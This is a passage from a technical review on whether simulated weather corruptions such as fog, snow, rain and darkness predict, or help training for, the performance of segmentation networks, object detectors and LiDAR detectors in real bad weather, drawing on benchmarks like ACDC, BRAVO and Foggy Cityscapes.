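Simulated snow may predict well simply because it is a hard test. At severity 3 it covers the image with bright streaks, and a network that still recognizes the street is probably robust in general. Simulated fog and brightness changes leave most edges intact, so scores on them may stay close to scores on clean images. This would explain why frost predicted real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest instead that frost and real fog change images in similar ways.

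Comparing simulated snow with the other real conditions could help decide between these explanations. If performance on simulated snow predicted performance in real rain and fog as well as it does in real snow, the resemblance to snow would not explain the correlation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes a strong correlation between performance on simulated snow and on ACDC in general, which hints that this might be the case.

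### The Swiss camera again

A network that handles ACDC's unfamiliar camera and streets well scores higher there in any weather, but not on the simulated images. Some of the disagreement between the tests may therefore come from the camera or the streets rather than from poor simulation of weather.

Changing the scenes can affect the ranking even when the corruptions stay the same. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compared each network's worst score under the 15 corruptions on Cityscapes with its worst score on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. The correlation was weak, although the networks' scores on uncorrupted images from the two datasets correlated closely. Each network was trained separately on each dataset, so the weak correlation isn't purely an effect of the test images.

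ACDC's labelled clear views now allow a better comparison, which neither correlation study makes. Researchers could measure each network's drop in accuracy from clear to snowy Swiss images, and its drop from clean Cityscapes images to the same images with simulated snow. Correlating the two drops across networks would remove most of the effect of the camera, the streets and each network's general quality.

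### Raindrops, flares and random backgrounds

The BRAVO Challenge, a 2024 competition in reliable segmentation, provides another test. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly 100 submissions scored on both real and altered images. The real images include the ACDC dataset, and the altered ones are Cityscapes validation images, including 500 with simulated raindrops on the lens, 308 with light flares and 329 in which random backgrounds replace the road and pavement.

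The organizers calculated how closely the submissions' scores on each set agreed:

| | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated raindrops | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Simulated light flares | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Random backgrounds | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Real fog | – | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Real rain | 0.92 | – | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Real snow | 0.92 | 0.97 | – | 0.80 |

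Most of these correlations are higher than the 0.759 in the 2025 study. But simulated raindrops correlate less strongly with real rain than with real fog or snow. Even random backgrounds, which have nothing to do with weather, correlate more strongly with real rain than simulated raindrops do. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a simulation reproduces the condition it is named after.

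Night is again the exception. Even results in real fog, rain and snow have correlations of only 0.72 to 0.80 with results at night, and results under simulated flares correlate about as well. More realistic simulations of daytime weather would therefore probably not help much in choosing a network for use at night.

These correlations are not directly comparable with those in the other studies, because the BRAVO score mostly measures confidence. It combines mIoU with five measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, using the harmonic mean, so the score is low if any one of them is low. One entry, the pre-trained network DINOv2 with an elaborate final stage called Mask2Former, had the highest mIoU in its team's comparison (78.2%) but a combined score of only 49.7. The same network with a simple final stage had an mIoU of 77.6% and a combined score of 70.0.

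### Choosing among similar networks

The challenge report also lists separate scores for seven versions of that team's network, which makes it possible to see what happens when the networks are similar:

| Version | Real bad weather (ACDC) | Simulated raindrops |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 69.4 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2, base | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| DINOv2, giant | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| DINOv2, large, finer image patches | 67.3 | 73.9 |
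| DINOv2, small | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| DeiT III, small | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2, giant, with Mask2Former | 49.1 | 60.1 |

The correlation calculated from these scores is 0.99 over all seven versions, but only 0.33 without the bottom two. The simulated raindrops clearly separate the two weak versions from the rest, but the version that ranks first on them is fourth on ACDC, and the one that ranks fourth is second on ACDC. A supplement to the report gives slightly different scores for some versions, but the correlations are similar (0.96 and 0.31).

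Five versions are far too few to establish a correlation of 0.33, but the drop shows how much the correlation depends on which networks are included. A study that ranges from U-Net to InternImage can find a high correlation mainly because old networks do badly on both tests. Someone choosing a network today would compare several strong ones, and the overall correlation of 0.759 may be far too optimistic for that choice. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* recommends generated images as a first step to filter out weak prototypes, and these results support that use.

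### Detectors and LiDAR

The evidence for detectors is much thinner. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested its 61 detectors only on simulated corruptions, so its finding that simulation can stand in for real conditions is based entirely on segmentation models. A detector can also fail in ways that segmentation scores don't capture, such as merging two distant pedestrians into one box.

*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) tested whether simulated weather looks real in LiDAR scans. It trained classifiers on real scans to tell snowy or foggy ones from clear ones, then applied them to KITTI scans with and without simulated weather. If a classifier labels a simulated scan as snowy, the simulation has reproduced something typical of snow, but that could be a single feature, such as a cloud of points near the sensor. The test doesn't show whether the detectors that do best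 in simulated snow also do best in real snow.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in photos of crowds, uses a similar check. Its simulated rain and snow must each fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photos on two image statistics. The researchers say this doesn't test whether rankings carry over to real weather. They also keep corruptions that rank the networks almost identically, because two effects can produce the same ranking for different reasons.

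Xiao and colleagues have already done half of such a test for LiDAR segmentation by scoring five networks on real scans in bad weather. Scoring the same five on simulated weather would show whether the simulation predicts which of them did worst, but measuring the correlation reliably would take many more networks.

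## Whether training on simulated weather helps in real weather

Engineers can also train networks on simulated weather. If simulated fog captures what makes real fog hard, a network trained on it should do better in real fog than one trained only on clear images. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence against the simulation, because the training method may be the problem.

Sakaridis and colleagues showed that the benefit of training on simulated fog can depend on the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. They further trained Dilation10, an early segmentation network, on 498 images from Foggy Cityscapes. Its mIoU on real foggy images rose from 34.9% to 37.8% when they gradually reduced the learning rate, but fell to 34.4% when they kept it constant.

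An improvement can also be misleading, because training on altered images may make a network more robust in general. It helps to check whether the network improves mainly in the kind of weather it trained on.

### Networks adapted to fog, tested on ACDC

For the ACDC paper, Sakaridis and colleagues tested several networks that researchers had already adapted to fog or night:

| Method | Training images besides Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
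|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | none | 46.4% | 29.0% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| SFSU | simulated fog | 45.6% | 29.5% | 51.6% | 41.4% |
| CMAda | simulated fog; unlabelled real fog from Zurich | 51.2% | 32.0% | 53.4% | 47.6% |
| GCMA | unlabelled images of Zurich by day, at twilight and at night | 52.4% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 53.8% |

SFSU, CMAda and GCMA appear to share the same underlying network. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses RefineNet for both SFSU and CMAda, and GCMA also starts from it. Simulated fog alone therefore seems to have slightly lowered the score in real fog, while GCMA did best there without training on any foggy images.

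CMAda improves almost as much in snow (4.3 points) as in fog (4.8), so much of its gain, like GCMA's, probably comes from the familiar GoPro camera and Swiss streets. But similar images don't guarantee a gain. MGCDA, which uses the same Zurich images as GCMA, scores only 45.9% in fog.

RefineNet reaches 63.6% in fog after training on ACDC's 400 labelled fog images, but simulated fog could not have closed most of that 17-point gap. DeepLabv3+ did almost as well in fog after training on rain images instead, so most of what a network learns from ACDC's fog images seems to have little to do with fog.

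### Small gains on Foggy Driving

Training on simulated fog had seemed to help more on Foggy Driving, a test set of 101 real images that Sakaridis and colleagues published with Foggy Cityscapes. They took 51 of the images with a phone around Zurich and found the other 50 on the web, and only 33 of the 101 have fine labels.

RefineNet's score on this set rose from 44.3% to 46.3% after training on the 498 images with simulated fog, and to 49.7% with another 20,000. For the larger set, a network rather than people labelled the original clear photos, and the researchers used those labels for the foggy versions.

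Thicker fog may be one reason the gain didn't carry over to ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that Foggy Driving contains mostly light or medium fog, whereas ACDC's makers discarded mild conditions. In tests on simulated fog, networks did well in fog up to the thickness they had trained on and worse in thicker fog.

At least part of the gain on Foggy Driving comes from how the fog looks. With the same photos and labels, a cruder simulation that filled gaps in the depth map with the nearest known value raised Dilation10 to only 36.2%, compared with 37.8% for the full method. The rest of the gain may partly reflect the choice of photos. All 498 show overcast skies, so further training on them could help on a foggy day even without added fog.

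Detection improved only for cars. Training with light simulated fog raised Fast R-CNN's AP on the 33 finely labelled images from 30.5% to 35.3% for cars but left it at 10.3% for people.

### Combining simulated and real fog

CMAda (curriculum model adaptation) combines simulated fog with unlabelled real images. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* introduced it together with Foggy Zurich, a set of 3,808 real images. The researchers filmed from inside the car because dew quickly covered the lens outside. They later labelled 40 dense-fog images for testing.

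The two-stage version works as follows:

1. A small network trains on Foggy Cityscapes to estimate how thick the fog in an image is. It then sorts the unlabelled real images from lightest to thickest.
2. The segmentation network trains on light simulated fog, with a visibility of about 600 metres.
3. It labels the real images that have light fog.
4. It trains on these and on thicker simulated fog, with a visibility of about 300 metres.

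Step 1 is also a useful test of the simulation. The researchers showed people pairs of real images and asked which was foggier. The network had trained only on simulated fog, and its answers matched 89.3% of theirs. The pairs were fairly easy, since the researchers used only images that were well apart in the network's own ranking. Simulated fog evidently captures how thicker fog changes an image, even if training on it adds little to segmentation.

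*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* reports what each kind of fog contributes to RefineNet's mIoU:

| Further training on | Foggy Zurich (40 images) | Foggy Driving (101 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 44.3% |
| Simulated fog | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| Unlabelled real fog from Zurich | 38.9% | 46.0% |
| Both, in two stages | 42.9% | 48.5% |
| Both, in three stages, with the real fog thickened | 46.8% | 49.8% |

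Training on real fog adds 4.3 points on Foggy Zurich, while training on simulated fog adds 1.7. On Foggy Driving, where the images come from other cameras, simulated fog does slightly better than real fog. Much of the real images' advantage on Foggy Zurich therefore probably comes from their being taken with the same camera in the same city as the test images.

Training on both simulated and real foggy images helps more than training on either alone, on both test sets. The researchers attribute this to the images' different weaknesses. Simulated images have reliable labels and thick fog, but they also contain artefacts. Real images show the true uneven structure of fog, but they have lighter fog and labels generated by a network.

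The thickening in the last row is surprisingly crude. It changes each pixel of a real foggy photo to

new brightness = r × old brightness + (1 − r) × airlight

where airlight is the colour of the fog and r is a single number for the whole image. Near and distant objects therefore lose the same share of their contrast, as they do in common-corruption fog. In the three-stage version, this step still raised the Foggy Zurich score from 43.7% to 46.8%. An effect can evidently be useful in training without being physically correct. The exact gain is uncertain, however, because the 40 test images contain only 27 people and 135 vehicles.

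Training on fully rendered streets can also help. Hahner and colleagues trained on their 25,000 rendered foggy scenes and beat earlier methods on real foggy images from around Zurich. Adding the earlier methods' training data improved their results further.

### Turning clear Swiss streets into bad weather

Shapiro and colleagues avoided the change of camera and country by starting from ACDC's labelled clear images. Their full pipeline works as follows:

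1. The CARLA simulator records a virtual drive in clear weather and replays it in fog, in rain and at night, with every car and pedestrian in the same place.
2. A diffusion model redraws the simulated images to look more like photos. It can also draw snow, which CARLA doesn't offer.
3. The software blends each redrawn image with the CARLA original. Buildings and sky come mostly from the diffusion model, and cars and traffic lights mostly from CARLA, which limits the damage from objects that the diffusion model draws badly.
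4. A translation network called DAUNIT learns from these pairs how to turn clear images into bad-weather ones.
5. DAUNIT converts the real clear ACDC images, which keep their original labels.

They compared this with plain augmentation, which uses ordinary image filters. The night filters darken the image, remove some colour and shift the rest away from blue. The rain filters add slanted lines, drops and blur.

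The segmentation test didn't use images from the full pipeline. Shapiro and colleagues combined the filtered images with the output of two shorter versions, one without the diffusion model and one without DAUNIT. This table shows how many points of mIoU each addition gained for the Rein network on ACDC's validation images, compared with training on ACDC's clear images alone:

| Added to the clear images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
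|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Plain augmentation and generated images | +3.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +2.7 |
| Real bad-weather images | +0.2 | +2.0 | +3.7 | +5.6 | +4.3 |

At night, training on simulated images gives nearly two thirds of the gain from training on real ones, but simply darkening images works as well as generating them. Neither method helps in fog, and in snow they give only about a sixth of the gain from real images.

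The generated images mainly improved results in clear weather, and the overall gain of 1.4 points shrinks to 0.4 without the clear test images. Shapiro and colleagues attribute the clear-weather improvement to the number of synthetic images, about five for every real bad-weather image. Some of the generated images also show virtual streets that aren't in ACDC, which may have made the training data more varied.

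### Detectors and generated weather

Using a diffusion model to make the simulated images look more realistic didn't help in the detection tests. EVA-02 scored 33.9% AP on ACDC's bad-weather images when trained on DAUNIT images made without the diffusion model, and 32.8% or less when trained on images made with it. Plain augmentation gave 33.3%, and including real bad-weather images in training gave 39.1%.

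Shapiro and colleagues also added one condition at a time to the clear training images. These are the AP scores for detection:

| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 44.6% | 31.9% | 21.8% | 39.8% |
| Real rain | 51.1% | 35.9% | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| Real night | 46.2% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 37.4% |
| Real snow | 51.4% | 34.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Generated fog | 46.5% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 37.4% |
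| Generated rain | 47.2% | 31.9% | 21.8% | 38.2% |
| Generated night | 48.4% | 31.3% | 21.3% | 38.4% |

Training on real rain, night or snow images gives the best score in the matching condition, but training on generated images never does. At night, for example, generated rain images help slightly more than generated night images. If the generated images captured what makes each condition difficult, they should help most in that condition, so any benefit here probably comes from having more varied images.

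Real fog images are an odd exception, since adding them to the training data helps a detector in fog less than any other addition in the table. ACDC's fog images contain relatively few difficult objects, which may make them poor training data for a detector.

### Rain with wet surfaces

*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) presents CascadeRS, which adds wet surfaces as well as falling rain. Training on these images raised SegFormer-B2's score on ACDC's real rain images from 78.2% to 80.0%. Another network, GCNet, improved more, and both kept most of their accuracy on clear Cityscapes images.

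The score is frequency-weighted IoU, which weights each class by its share of the pixels, so it mostly reflects road, buildings and sky. For the example image with only road and one pedestrian, where mIoU was 73.5%, the weighted score would be 95%. Better labelling of wet roads, which would still be useful, could therefore account for almost all of a 1.8-point gain, without any improvement on pedestrians.

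### Simulated fog and snow for LiDAR

The clearest evidence that simulation can capture real weather comes from LiDAR. Two studies trained detectors on clear-weather scans from Seeing Through Fog and tested them on real bad-weather scans with the same sensor and labelling rules.

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scans. They gave each scan a random fog density, from no fog to a visibility of 50 metres. They also tested an earlier simulation that the makers of Seeing Through Fog had based on measurements in a fog chamber. These are average 3D AP scores for cars over the five detectors, at a required overlap of 50%:

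| Training scans | Dense fog | Light fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 41.5% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| Earlier fog simulation | 43.4% | 69.0% | 75.6% |
| New fog simulation | 44.3% | 69.6% | 75.5% |

All five detectors improved in dense fog, by 1.0 to 4.6 points, while the averages in light fog and clear weather barely changed. If the improvement came from a general benefit of more varied training data, it would probably have appeared in those conditions too, so the detectors seem to have learned something specific to dense fog. For pedestrians, however, three detectors improved and two got worse.

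Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, did the same for snow with seven detectors, adding simulated snowfall to one training scan in ten. They also simulated wet ground, which makes road points disappear. Their scoring is stricter than in the fog study, so the two tables aren't comparable. These are average AP scores for cars within 80 metres:

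| Training scans | Heavy snow | Light snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36.9% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Simulated fog | 36.6% | 38.7% | 42.1% |
| LISA, an earlier snow simulation | 36.4% | 38.7% | 42.6% |
| New snow simulation | 38.2% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| New snow simulation and wet ground | 38.0% | 39.1% | 42.8% |

The type of simulation determines whether training on it helps in real snow. Simulated fog doesn't help, and neither does LISA, which weakens every point according to its distance. The new simulation weakens only the points whose beams hit a virtual snowflake, and training on it improved all seven detectors in heavy snow. Simulating wet ground as well adds no improvement on average, although it helps some detectors.

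Deleting suspected snow points lowered the average in heavy snow by about a point compared with leaving them in, because the filter also removed points from real objects.

The gains are small compared with the losses. Dense fog lowers the average by 34 points, and training on simulated fog recovers fewer than 3 of them. Points missing from the scans are probably the main reason, as in FogDrive. Neither study trained a detector on real fog or snow, so it isn't clear how much of the loss training on real scans could recover.

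### How much real images add

Among camera tasks, night segmentation benefits most from simulation. Besides the gains on ACDC, training on restyled Cityscapes images added nearly 12 points on Dark Zurich, although the restyling network had learned from real night images. Results for camera detection at night are less encouraging, as EVA-02 reached an AP of 22.1% with the best synthetic training data, compared with 25.6% when its training included real bad-weather images.

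Training on real images improves Rein by an average of 3.9 points across ACDC's four conditions, while training on simulated images improves it by about 1. The simulated set was roughly five times as large, so each real image appears to help far more than a simulated one. Measuring the difference exactly would require training on equal numbers of both. The real bad-weather images also show different traffic from the clear-weather images, which may explain some of their advantage.

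Labelling ACDC's 1,600 bad-weather training images took about 5,300 hours, or 3.3 hours per image. That is a lot of work for an average gain of 3.9 points. CMAda's combination of labelled simulated fog and unlabelled real fog is an attractive alternative because unlabelled images can be collected just by driving with a camera in the right weather.
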